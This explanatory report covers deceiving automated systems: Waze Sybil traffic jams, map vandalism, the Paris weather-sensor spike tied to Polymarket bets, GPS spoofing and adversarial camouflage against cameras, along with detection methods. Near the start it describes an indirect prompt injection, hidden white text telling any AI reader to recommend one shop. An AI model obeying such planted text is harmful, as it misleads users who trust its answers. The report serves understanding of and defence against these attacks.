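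A web page can also contain an indirect prompt injection. Suppose the owner of the fictional Orchard Street Cycle Repair writes on a web page, in white letters on a white background, that any AI reading it should recommend his shop and ignore the others. Visitors can't see the sentence, but software that extracts the page's text may pass it to the model. Google's spam policy forbids hiding text this way to manipulate its search.

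Developers can train an assistant to ignore every instruction in the web pages it uses as evidence, whereas a car has to obey some of the signs it reads. As with printed signs, though, ignoring instructions wouldn't protect the assistant from a false claim such as "Orchard Street Cycle Repair has been open since 1998".

### Defences in the search itself

Ray and Blumenthal want Google to take business phone numbers only from its databases of vetted information, and Ray would prefer no AI Overview at all for such questions. Relying on Google's business profiles would protect some callers from scammers, but the available figures suggest that it would send others to the wrong department. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions about companies' phone numbers to seven assistants, which gave a number 91% of the time.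 Of those numbers, 64% appeared on the company's customer service page, but only 27% matched its Google Business Profile, the entry that a company manages on Google Search and Maps. Seer Interactive suspects that the profiles often list a corporate office.

The 36% in the title shouldn't be read as a rate of fraud, because a hotel chain can have many genuine phone numbers and may not list them all on its service page. The figures are also rough. The agency gives the worst assistant's accuracy as 68%, which can't be right if the average on the same measure was 64%.

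An assistant can also decline to answer. When Gizmodo asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for the Emirates phone number, it refused to give one, explained that many of the numbers online were unreliable and pointed to the airline's website. This protects the caller but adds a step. Perplexity probably doesn't normally respond this way, since it gave a number 99% of the time in Seer Interactive's test. Aurascape had just used Emirates as its main example, so Perplexity may have fixed that case before reporters tried it. A test of refusals would have to cover companies that haven't been in the news, and count how often the assistant withholds correct numbers as well as false ones.

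Links to sources help less than one might expect. In Seer Interactive's test, 93% of the numbers appeared on the page that the assistant cited, so the assistants had rarely made them up. But far fewer matched the company's own service page, and 59% of the cited sources belonged to third parties. A user who finds the number on the linked page has confirmed only that the assistant copied it correctly. Describing the source in the answer itself might help more, for example "this number comes from a document on a university's website". The traveller would then get the cue that a list of search results would have given her, without clicking.

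## How can traffic data, shared maps and weather readings be falsified?

Software that imitates slow-moving phones can make a map show a traffic jam on an empty road, and a burst of heat beside one thermometer can change a city's recorded high. In both cases, the system receiving the data may be working perfectly. How long the error lasts depends largely on who else is measuring the same thing, and on whether anyone has copied or acted on the data before it is corrected.

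### How phone positions become a traffic estimate

A phone calculates its position from satellite signals, and a navigation app periodically sends that position to a server. The server matches the positions to a road and works out the phone's speed from the distance and time between them. It then combines the speeds of all the phones on that stretch. If the result is too low for the type of road, the app colours the road red and adds the delay to its journey time estimates.

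In 2016 a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out how Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, combined those speeds. (It isn't the team that tested traffic signs on commercial cars, though both have a lead researcher called Wang.) Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same point and compared the speeds that Waze displayed. The results fitted this formula:

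$$S=\frac{S_{\text{maj}}\cdot\max(N_s,N_f)+\bar{S}\cdot\min(N_s,N_f)}{N_s+N_f}$$

Here $N_s$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of slow and fast cars, $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the speed of whichever group is larger, and $\bar{S}$ is the ordinary average speed of all the cars. The formula gives extra weight to the majority.

Suppose five cars drive on a highway, some at 10 mph and the rest at 65. If two are slow, the ordinary average is 43 mph, but the formula gives 56. If three are slow, the ordinary average is 32 mph and the formula gives 19. Waze marked highways as congested below 40 mph, so changing one car from fast to slow is enough to make it mark this clear highway as congested.

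Giving more weight to what most cars report makes sense, because one van stopping for a delivery shouldn't make a whole street show as congested. But it also lets anyone who can fake more cars than are really on the street control the estimate. Similarly, if a shared map is updated by majority vote, a sticker that fools most of a fleet would put an error on the map.

### Jams made by simulated cars

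Wang and colleagues created false congestion on three quiet roads in Texas, then on 18 roads in five other US states and British Columbia. A single simulated car driving slowly was enough every time, because one car is the majority of the traffic on an empty road. The speed threshold was 40 mph where the limit was 65, 20 mph where it was 45, and 15 mph where it was 25.

If nobody else drove past, the jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes. Once the estimated speed returned to normal, the jam disappeared within two to five minutes. To test whether an attacker could keep a jam going despite honest drivers, the researchers sent three slow cars and two fast ones through an area every ten minutes. The fast cars stood in for the honest drivers. The jam lasted the full 50 minutes of the test.

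They also simulated 1,000 cars at once, crawling along a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph. Waze showed the jam after five minutes and kept it on the map for the rest of the hour-long test. The cars were Sybil devices, fakes that pose as independent users. All 1,000 ran on one ordinary server, using 11% of its memory and 2% of its processor, so computing power is hardly a limit at this scale. An attacker who had to buy a phone for each car would spend much more.

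A false traffic jam on Waze diverted drivers only if the detour would be quicker than the supposedly congested route. If the false jam adds 6 minutes and the detour adds 10, the driver stays on the road, finds it clear and helps to correct the estimate. The attack therefore works best where there is a good alternative route.

The researchers ran most of their tests between 2 and 5 a.m., kept checking for real Waze users nearby, and stopped two tests when some appeared. These precautions were responsible, but they limit the evidence to roads without traffic. On a busy urban road, the attacker would have to outnumber the real phones, and the formula may not hold there or in Waze's current software.

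False reports of accidents, hazards and road closures took even less effort, because one simulated phone could place them anywhere. The team tried this at more than 50 locations. A report lasted about half an hour unless two users in a row marked it as "not there", but a second fake user could keep it active by thanking the first.

### Showing that two phones have met

A service could require proof of each phone's location, but Wang and colleagues considered that impractical because it would require new equipment in phones or mobile masts. They proposed an easier check of whether a phone has ever been near other people's phones. A simulated car can't have been, because it has no radio and isn't on the road.

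When two Waze users are near each other, the server has one phone broadcast a random string as the name of a Wi-Fi network. The other phone has to pick up the string and send it back. If it succeeds, the server stores a collocation edge, a record that the two devices were physically close. In tests with real phones in cars at about 65 mph, the exchange worked 98% of the time under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

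Over months, these records form a network of who has met whom. The attacker can connect fake cars to one another at will, because he or she controls both ends of the exchange. But to connect them to the rest of the network, the attacker has to take a real phone out and meet real drivers.

A ranking method called SybilRank makes use of this bottleneck. It gives some trust to a few known places, such as the public Wi-Fi of a hotel or café, and passes it along the network in steps:

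$$T_{k+1}(v)=\sum_{u}T_k(u)\,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_{x}w_{ux}}$$

$T_k(u)$ is the trust device $u$ holds after $k$ steps, and $w_{uv}$ is the number of times $u$ and $v$ have met. Each device divides its trust among its contacts in proportion to how often it has met them. After a few steps, the method divides each device's trust by its number of connections and ranks the devices by the result.

Suppose a real driver has recorded 50 meetings, one of them with the attacker's phone. That phone receives 2% of the driver's trust. If it splits that 2% equally among 1,000 fake cars, each gets 0.002%, and adding more fakes makes each share smaller.

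The researchers tested the ranking in a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fakes. When the fakes all depended on one real phone, a randomly chosen fake ranked below a randomly chosen real user more than 98% of the time, even after that phone had formed 50,000 connections. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance.

This would make a large group of fakes expensive, but it works less well against a small one. With only 20 fakes, the figure fell to 90%. Wang and colleagues consider that effective, and it is a good ranking, but it is less useful to a company deciding whom to block. An average fake would rank above about 1,000 of the 10,000 real users, so blocking it by rank alone would mean blocking those people too. On a quiet road, an attacker would also need only one fake car.

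Real users who rarely meet anyone could also look suspicious. The simulated meetings were based on general patterns of human contact, not Waze records, and rural drivers may have far fewer meetings. The Wi-Fi exchange worked on a real highway, but the network built from it has been tested only in simulation.

*Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the study, reports that the findings led to significant security and privacy improvements at Waze. The changes the researchers described in 2016 mainly addressed another problem they had found, which was that simulated users could follow real ones. From April 2016, the app sent users' positions only while they were driving and hid the start and end of each trip. Those changes protect drivers from stalkers, but they don't stop a simulated car from reporting that it is stuck in traffic.

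### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

The artist Simon Weckert used 99 real phones to create a false traffic jam on Google Maps in Berlin. In a video released in 2020, somebody pulls the phones in a handcart along streets that include the one outside Google's office, and the streets turn from green to red on the map. Each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020).

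The trick worked only while the cart was moving. If a vehicle drove past at normal speed, Maps showed normal traffic again.

The second limit is surprising if Google counts phones as Waze did in 2016. With 99 phones at 3 mph and one car at 30, the Waze formula estimates about 3 mph, so the car should have made no difference. Google may have treated phones moving together as a single vehicle, as it would need to do for a bus full of passengers. Or it may have inferred that the road was clear, since a car can't normally drive at full speed through a real jam. Either rule would be harder to fool with many fakes than a simple majority, but Weckert's account doesn't have enough detail to show which one Google used, if any.

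Google did not dispute the stunt. It replied that it enjoys creative uses of Maps "via car or cart or camel", and that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but could not yet identify wagons. Before Google responded, an engineer who worked on Google Maps wrote that he believed the trick was possible, though Android Authority warned that the video might be a ruse.

Collocation edges would probably not have exposed Weckert's cart, because the phones were real, were on the street, and could have exchanged Wi-Fi names with any driver who passed. The method would still have forced him to obtain 99 phones, 99 SIM cards and someone to pull the cart.

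### Copies of a false map

An error corrected in one database may remain in other services that have already copied it. In 2016, Google Maps did not copy false traffic jams from Waze, but it did copy false reports of accidents, roadworks and objects on the road. Wang and colleagues found that Google displayed these reports without checking them, about two minutes after they appeared on Waze. A driver who compared the two apps might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

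In 2018, someone gave New York City an antisemitic name on a shared map, and the false label was copied into maps that Mapbox supplied to other firms' apps. Mapbox combined more than 130 sets of data and used software to inspect changes before publishing them. According to its *Response to Hate Speech Attack*, the software immediately flagged the edit and held it for review, but a human error then led to its publication. The company removed the label within an hour.

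The software was flagging more than 70,000 changes a day. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each, they would need about 580 hours a day, or more than 70 people working eight-hour shifts. If one flagged change in 1,000 were malicious and reviewers wrongly approved 1% of those, about five malicious edits a week would still get through. These proportions are invented, but they illustrate how human review can miss even obvious vandalism, and a road moved by 20 metres is much harder to spot.

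Some users may also have seen the label for longer than the hour that Mapbox took to correct it. Suppose that a vandal changes a name on a public map at 9:00 and a volunteer restores it at 9:30. A map company that copied the data at 9:10 would have the false name and may not take another copy until the following week. An app that stores maps on the phone may update even later, and a printed map or saved screenshot will never update. Companies can reduce the problem by waiting a few days before accepting a change, so that volunteers have time to undo vandalism, but a newly closed bridge would then still appear open on the map for those few days.

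Reviewers can check a doubtful road or building against aerial photographs. But image generators can produce a plausible aerial view of a building that doesn't exist, so the photograph has to come from a provider the reviewer trusts, not from the person who proposed the edit. It also has to be recent, since a genuine one taken before the building went up would make a true report look false.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

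In April 2026, a weather station at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport twice recorded a sudden rise in temperature that settled bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events. The station, which belongs to France's national weather service, Météo-France, was the only one Polymarket used to settle its daily contract on the highest temperature in Paris.

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) gives the fullest account of the weather readings. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* and NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) provide most of the details about the bets.

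| | 6 April | 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | About 18°C through the afternoon | A high of 18.8°C, then a fall to 16.9°C |
| Spike | A rise of about 4°C at around 7 p.m. | A rise to 21.9°C within 12 minutes, in the evening |
| Reported bets | $735 on 21°C won nearly $14,000 | $119 against a high of 18°C made a profit of $21,398; $500 on 22°C became more than $3,000 |

News reports disagree about the first day. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, say the winning bet was on 22°C. Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, puts one user's profit at almost €30,000, about twice the figure in the other accounts. The two contracts together attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual amount for a Paris temperature contract that month.

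The $119 bet paid out $21,517, including the stake, so the trader paid about 0.6 cents for each dollar of the payout. That price suggests that the other traders, on average, put the chance of the result at roughly 0.6%.

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed both spikes and told Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers. After its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on the data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments".

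Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, on 19 April. Mealha reports that the company neither cancelled the contracts nor refunded the bets, although it had delayed settling disputed contracts before. The readings could be removed from the climate record, but the bets had already been paid out.

### How much of the Paris case is proven

There is strong evidence that the readings did not reflect the weather. NPR reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no such spike at any other station in the area. The temperature also fell again soon afterwards. On 15 April, humidity dropped abruptly, as it does when something heats the air around a sensor without adding moisture. A natural burst of warm, dry air would have the same effect, but one strong enough to raise the temperature by 5°C should have left some trace at neighbouring stations.

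Somebody probably caused the spike, though this has not been publicly proven. A faulty sensor can also produce a spike at one station, and the main evidence against a fault is a physical finding that Météo-France has not described. Hallali told Insurance Journal that "there was a data manipulation". He knows the station well, but his company sells checks of such data, and he has not published evidence that would by itself rule out a fault. The widely reported claim that someone used a hairdryer is speculation from online forums.

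The case against the bettors is even weaker. Some of their accounts were new, and one bettor, whose winning bet was 20 times their usual size, deleted their account after meteorologists questioned the reading. This is suspicious, but weather traders watch live data, and someone who saw the temperature jump could have bought cheap contracts before the rest of the market reacted, without having touched the sensor. The published reports don't give the minute each bet was placed, which matters because a bet placed before the spike would be much harder to explain innocently.

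The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. On 16 July the French gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) mentions that weather sensors "may have been hacked" and criticises the platform for having no system for identifying its users. The legal ground for the block, however, was the site's promotion of unauthorised gambling, not a finding about the thermometer. None of these accounts reports an arrest or a charge.

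### Why one instrument is easy to exploit

The contract's wording made a brief error unusually valuable, because it paid on the day's highest temperature. If a sensor reads 5°C too high for 12 minutes, the average for the day rises by

$$5\times\frac{12}{1440}\approx 0.04$$

degrees, too little to change almost any bet. The maximum on 15 April rose from 18.8°C to 21.9°C, or by 3.1 degrees. An average dilutes a short error among all the correct readings, while a maximum keeps the error and throws the correct readings away.

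Using the middle reading from several stations would also help. If three stations record highs of 18.4, 18.8 and 21.9°C, the middle value is 18.8°C, and an attacker would have to falsify a second station to move it far. After the switch to Le Bourget, a single thermometer still decided the bets, though the switch may have been an improvement if that station is harder to reach.

A middle value discards true local extremes along with false ones. A hailstorm may hit a single station, and a farmer insured against hail wants that reading to count. The same problem affects parametric insurance, which pays automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, without proof of loss. The insurer could accept the local reading but delay payment for a day if neighbouring stations disagree. Polymarket could have done this in April, because both spikes drew objections quickly.

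Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that Polymarket's rival Kalshi arranged in August 2026 to settle some of its weather markets with data from a new source, The Weather Company, which runs the Weather Channel app. Betting on climate and weather at Kalshi was then on course to reach $1.1 billion a year, so the incentive to cheat is growing. People can interfere with a thermometer much more easily than with the weather, over which Gil says they have very little control. Whether the new arrangement protects bettors depends on how many instruments contribute to each figure and who compares their readings.

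The station's readings go into climate records, but Hallali points out that pilots and air traffic controllers also use them for takeoffs, landings and the choice of runway. Warm air gives a wing less lift, so a falsely high temperature would mostly make a crew too cautious at takeoff, while a falsely low one would be more dangerous. Any risk to aircraft in this case would have been a side effect of an attempt to win a bet.

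### False positions at sea

A ship's reported position can also depend on one instrument, its satellite receiver. The simulated cars on Waze simply submitted false coordinates, but a radio transmitter can deceive a real receiver whose software is working correctly. The receiver times the signals from several satellites and works out its distance from each:

$$\rho_i=\lVert x-s_i\rVert+c\,b$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the measured distance to satellite $i$, $x$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the receiver's clock error. Position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

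Satellite navigation signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. This is called jamming, and a crew will usually notice it because the receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing replaces the signals with imitations, so the receiver keeps giving a position, but a false one. A timing error of one microsecond in a signal changes the measured distance to the satellite by 300 metres. If every signal is late by the same amount, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and its position doesn't change. A spoofer therefore has to imitate the signals of several satellites so that they agree on the same false position.

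Large ships broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions and supplies public ship-tracking websites. If a spoofer feeds a false position to a ship's GPS receiver, the crew unknowingly broadcasts it and the websites repeat it. A crew can also falsify the broadcast to hide a visit to a port, and someone on land can transmit messages for a ship that doesn't exist, as the researchers did with cars. Coastal radar can expose all three deceptions because it detects ships directly. Far out at sea, a tracking service may have nothing to compare with the broadcast until a satellite photographs the area.

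## Who deceives machine vision in public today, and with what result?

Activists, pranksters, privacy campaigners and armies have all tried to deceive machines in public, mostly with ordinary objects rather than computed patterns. People who deceive machines for money have tended to supply false data, such as the Google Maps listings for invented locksmiths.

### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to stop a driverless taxi in San Francisco by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group wanted to prevent Waymo and Cruise from expanding. California's regulator was about to decide whether the companies' taxis could operate in the city around the clock.

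Putting a cone on the bonnet exploits the car's caution. A cone normally marks a hazard or a closed lane. On the bonnet it marks neither, but it stays directly in front of the car. The software presumably detects the cone correctly but can't establish that driving on is safe, so the car stays where it is. A more accurate detector therefore wouldn't help. The maker could program the car to ignore things on its bonnet, but then it would also ignore a person there.

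Safe Street Rebel argued that the taxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and spied on the public. The city's fire chief said her department had logged 66 incidents with the taxis since May 2022, including cars that ran over hoses or drove into active fire scenes. Cruise replied that it gave free rides to late-night workers and had delivered more than two million meals. It also said that deliberately obstructing its cars risked causing congestion, which is hard to dispute because a taxi stopped by a cone blocks a street much as a broken-down one does.

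Cruise said the cones had little impact on its fleet, and Taylor gives no count of the cars stopped. The cones won the group a lot of attention, but the regulator still approved the expansion in August 2023.

### Fifty taxis to a dead end

In July 2025 Riley Walz, a 23-year-old engineer, gathered 50 people at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street. They each ordered a Waymo at the same time and didn't get in. According to SFist (2025), each paid a $5 no-show fee. Walz says Waymo eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning.

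The phones, the customers and the street were all real, so the cars' cameras had nothing false to record. The only false part was the claim that 50 people wanted a ride. Every phone would have passed the check that researchers proposed for Waze, which looks for phones that have never been near anyone else's. An unusual number of orders from one street might have raised suspicion, but Walz compared the situation to the end of a big concert, when the demand would be genuine.

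Walz treated the event as a joke and praised the company's response. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered*, calls it a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with requests so that real customers can't use it. I don't think the two descriptions conflict.

A neighbour who needed a taxi that night couldn't get a Waymo, whatever the pranksters' motive. Hong also quotes Louay Abdelkader of the vehicle software company QNX, who wants lawmakers to treat cybersecurity as they once treated airbags. Ordinary cybersecurity would have done little to prevent this prank, because the pranksters used the app as Waymo designed it.

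Nearly all the evidence comes from Walz. Waymo didn't respond to Hong's questions, and neither article establishes how many of the 50 cars arrived.

### A Toyota wrapped against plate readers

An automated number-plate reader photographs passing cars and stores each plate with the time and place. The best-known American maker is Flock Safety, which says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology. A campaign group counts more than 130,000 AI-powered readers on American streets, according to *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026).

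Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* lists details besides the number plate that Flock says its system can use, including make, colour, damage, roof racks and stickers. Because hiding the plate would leave these visible, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist from Kansas City, tried to stop the software from recognising a car at all. His program generated a pattern, checked whether detection software still found the object underneath, and adjusted the pattern if it did. TechSpot reports that he ran about 31 million such tests and says he defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

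In August 2026 Swearingen took the pattern to Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software "logged nothing", according to the security company Bitdefender.

The video that Donut Media released afterwards makes the result look much less impressive. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three stages. With no wrap, the software was more than 90% confident that it was seeing a vehicle. With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Swearingen says the camera saves no photograph below 75% confidence, but that figure does not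 come from Flock.

This is weak evidence that the pattern itself works. Carscoops doesn't report the number of drives or compare the car with one wrapped in plain vinyl. Windows probably help a detector recognise a car, so covering them in any colour might lower its confidence, just as plain squares on a stop sign did in the tests on a small research car. The 11 open-source detectors don't settle the question either, because patterns that fooled research models mostly failed on commercial cars. Swearingen says in Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that he can easily beat a single model, but that finding one pattern that beats many is hard.

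None of these reports quotes a reply from Flock about the test. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, did speak to Anderson about the wider opposition, and said that people with concerns should take them to their city council. The wrap may pose little threat to Flock, because a police officer looking for this particular Yaris would need only a description of it.

### Shirts that hide a person

Simon Weckert, the artist behind the cart of 99 phones in Berlin, has designed a shirt to confuse cameras that detect people. In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter stands before a camera whose software draws a box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappears when he holds up the shirt and returns when he takes it away. Weckert made the shirt after Berlin's police installed object-recognition cameras outside a busy underground station.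 He worries that software that detects people lying on the ground will result in police being sent to homeless people.

Unlike many such claims, the demonstration could be repeated on the spot. But fooling one camera with a shirt held up to it is easier than fooling a camera on a pole when the shirt is worn, creased and half hidden by a bag. Academic tests have been small. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reviewed seven studies of adversarial hats, clothing and glasses. Six of them included participant numbers, which totalled 25. Only one included the participants' race, so the studies provide little evidence on whether the designs work equally well for everyone.

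Sellers of patterned clothing and of recognition software also have a stake in whether the clothing works. Swearingen set out to raise $5,000 for a line of patterned clothing and raised more than $40,000. He keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their software on them, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from testing them. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that when the Italian label Cap_able promoted clothes against facial recognition, the recognition company NtechLab answered that its technology works anyway.

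Another designer printed shirts with shapes that look like number plates, to make number-plate readers record cars that aren't there. A successful shirt would put false entries in a police database instead of hiding its wearer. DeFlock The USA's *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026) warns that there are no data on how consistently the shirts work, and that they could give people a false sense of security. The warning is somewhat more credible because the site campaigns against these cameras and presumably wants the shirts to work.

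### The case for the cameras and the case against

The privacy argument is mainly about stored data. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told Anderson that police can look up where any driver was at a given time, including trips to a doctor or a daycare centre. Officers have used the system to stalk former partners, and a Texas sheriff's office used it to track a woman who may have had an abortion. Drivers can't opt out, so Swearingen describes his patterns as a way to do so.

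Police answer that the readers find stolen cars and missing people. Ledonne, a reporter in Kansas City, describes the arrest of a man suspected of a shooting after a Flock camera identified his vehicle. Anderson also mentions a preliminary study suggesting that the cameras deter car theft. The City of Lee's Summit, Missouri, explains in *Public Safety Tools* that its readers take still images, don't use facial recognition and don't follow a car from camera to camera in real time. This limits what the readers can do, but it doesn't address Garvie's concern about searches made later. Flock partly responded to that concern in August 2026, when it shortened the storage period it recommends and began cutting off officers who appear to misuse the system.

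Critics also point to errors, though one popular figure is misleading. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis by a Californian police department, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent to police. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) says that cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29% of the time, which looks like the same result turned round. But alerts are a tiny and unusual share of all readings. Suppose 100,000 cars pass a camera and 10 of them are stolen. If the camera catches all 10 and mistakes 25 other plates for ones on the police list, the share of false alerts is

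$$\frac{25}{25+10}\approx 0.71$$

although it has misread only 0.025% of the cars in a way that matters. The 71% is still a serious problem for the people whom police stop by mistake. It just doesn't mean that the cameras can't read.

A covering that worked would protect a car thief as well as a protester. City councils can weigh protesters' privacy against the need to catch thieves, and so far they have done far more than camouflage to reduce surveillance by these cameras. At least 100 cities have switched them off or cancelled contracts, according to the campaign group DeFlock.

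### Laws on obscured plates

Most American states prohibit drivers from obscuring a number plate. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* quotes section 5201 of California's Vehicle Code, which also bans any product that "obstructs or impairs the reading or recognition" of a plate by an electronic device that police or toll operators use. A sticker that leaves a plate readable to people but not to software would therefore be illegal there. Florida tightened its law in October 2025, and a driver who knowingly obscures a plate can now go to jail for up to 60 days.

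A patterned wrap on the bodywork less clearly breaks these rules, which concern the plate. Covering the windows would probably break separate rules on the driver's view.

Many products meant to hide license plates from cameras don't seem worth the legal risk. Motor1 reports that a driver in Queens, New York, paid $56 for two anti-camera stickers and got a ticket when police noticed them. The seller conceded that some modern cameras may still read a plate through the stickers.

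### Tyres, paint and wooden launchers

Militaries deceived human observers long before they had to deceive software. In the First World War, warships carried zigzag "dazzle" paint to confuse the enemy. The war in Ukraine has revived several old methods at a time when some weapons and analysts use image recognition.

In 2023 satellite images showed car tyres laid across Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones, and that nobody knew whether they would work. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings, for example, make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft.

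The second explanation is technically plausible. Some missiles compare the view from their camera with a stored picture of the target as they approach. Tyres break up the outline of the wing and change its contrast with the concrete, so the match gets worse. A missile that steers only by coordinates would be unaffected. Neither official gave test results or spoke for Russia, so the purpose of the tyres remains an inference and the size of their effect is unknown.

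In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked bombers at several Russian air bases, and Ukraine's footage shows drones reaching aircraft with tyres on their wings. Pilots guided drones over video links, and a person can easily recognise a bomber under a layer of tyres. The attack is good evidence that tyres don't stop a piloted drone, but it didn't test whether they confuse an image-matching missile.

Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft on the ground at its bases. Analysts identified these paintings in satellite images. A painted bomber has no height and casts no shadow, but a model that recognizes aircraft only by their shape from above might still count it as real.

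Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The claim comes from one side in the war, and it concerns Russian crews who chose targets from drone video, so it doesn't show that a decoy can fool automatic target recognition. To measure that, an army would have to run the same recognition system on real and dummy launchers and publish how often it confused them, which armies seldom do.

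The laws of war permit ruses such as camouflage and decoys. They prohibit soldiers from feigning protected status, for example by marking a military vehicle as an ambulance. A decoy is meant to attract fire, so it may endanger civilians if an army places it near their homes.

### Do crude methods predominate?

Most publicly known cases involve crude methods, but they aren't a fair sample because subtle deception is harder to detect. A traffic cone on a car's bonnet is hard to miss, whereas a subtle pattern that makes a car brake may look like a software fault. If a painted aircraft fools every analyst, they record it as a real one. If people made 100 crude attempts and 100 subtle ones, and the public learned of 90 crude ones but only 5 subtle ones, about 95% of known cases would be crude even though both kinds were equally common.

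Whether the public learns of a deception can depend on the person responsible. Walz's Waymo prank took place in July 2025, and the press covered it in October, after he had posted about it. Someone who wanted to harm the company or sell the method would have had no reason to post anything.

Publicity can also exaggerate the role of subtle methods, because artists, researchers and clothing sellers want to publicize their successes but not their failures. The Yaris received wide coverage for a test that a body wrap alone had failed.

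Crude methods are probably more common than computed patterns even after allowing for these distortions, though the public record can't show by how much. A cone or a false order works without any knowledge of the model, costs very little and can be tried again the next day. A computed pattern takes expertise to make and may fail on a system that its maker couldn't test.

| Case | Cost | Result | Strength of evidence |
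|---|---|---|---|
| Cone on a robotaxi, 2023 | A cone | The car stops | Good that it works, poor on how many cars it stopped |
| Fifty false ride orders, 2025 | $250 in fees | No rides within two blocks until morning | Moderate, mostly the organiser's account |
| Wrapped Toyota, 2026 | A full vinyl wrap | The camera failed to trigger once the windows were covered | Weak, with no plain wrap for comparison |
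| Weckert's shirt | One patterned shirt | The software stopped detecting a person | Weak, one demonstration |
| Anti-camera plate stickers | $56 for two | Police ticketed the driver | One case, plus the seller's own admission |
| Wooden rocket launchers, 2022 | Far less than a missile | At least ten missiles drawn | Moderate for deceiving people, none for deceiving AI |
| Tyres on bombers, from 2023 | Old tyres | Piloted drones still reached the aircraft, effect on image matching unknown | Weak, official opinions without test results |
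| Painted aircraft | Paint | Analysts identified them | Good for known cases, silent on any that succeeded |

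## How reliably can such deception be detected?

Existing detectors catch many adversarial patches and much map vandalism, but they mostly measure whether an input is unusual, and a false input may look ordinary. Suppose a camera records a "30" sign on a road where the map gives a limit of 50. Software can check the image for abnormal patterns, such as a printed patch, and compare the sign with other evidence, such as the map. But the sign would look normal and conflict with the map whether the council lowered the limit last week or a prankster put up a standard sign overnight, so neither check shows whether the sign is false.

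### What patch detectors measure

Computed patches often contain more irregular detail than the scene around them. Jedi, a detector from 2023, moves a small window across the image and calculates the entropy at each position, which measures how unpredictable the pixels are:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the window's pixels with brightness $i$. A window that covers only plain white wall has an entropy of 0, and one whose pixels are spread evenly over 16 brightness levels has an entropy of 4. Jedi fills in the high-entropy areas before passing the image to the model.

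A patch also has to influence the model strongly from a small area. A detector called Themis looks for a region that produces an unusually dense group of strong responses in the model's first layer. It then covers that region, runs the model again, and reports an attack if the output changes. ObjectSeeker uses only masking. For each of 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines, it hides one side of the image and then the other, producing 120 masked images. If the model detects a person in one of these but not in the full image, something in the hidden part may have been suppressing the detection.

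Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) point out in *SpaNN* that most such methods compare the image with a fixed threshold, and an attacker can design a patch to stay below it. Their detector applies 20 thresholds to the model's first-layer responses and records how the clusters of strong responses change as the threshold rises. They compared it with four other detectors on patches that had successfully fooled a model. The first two columns of the table cover patches that hide objects from an object-detection model in two photo collections, and the last covers patches that make a classifier mislabel a picture.

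| Method | INRIA | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 90.2% | 86.1% | 96.7% |
| Themis | 87.9% | 80.5% | 97.7% |
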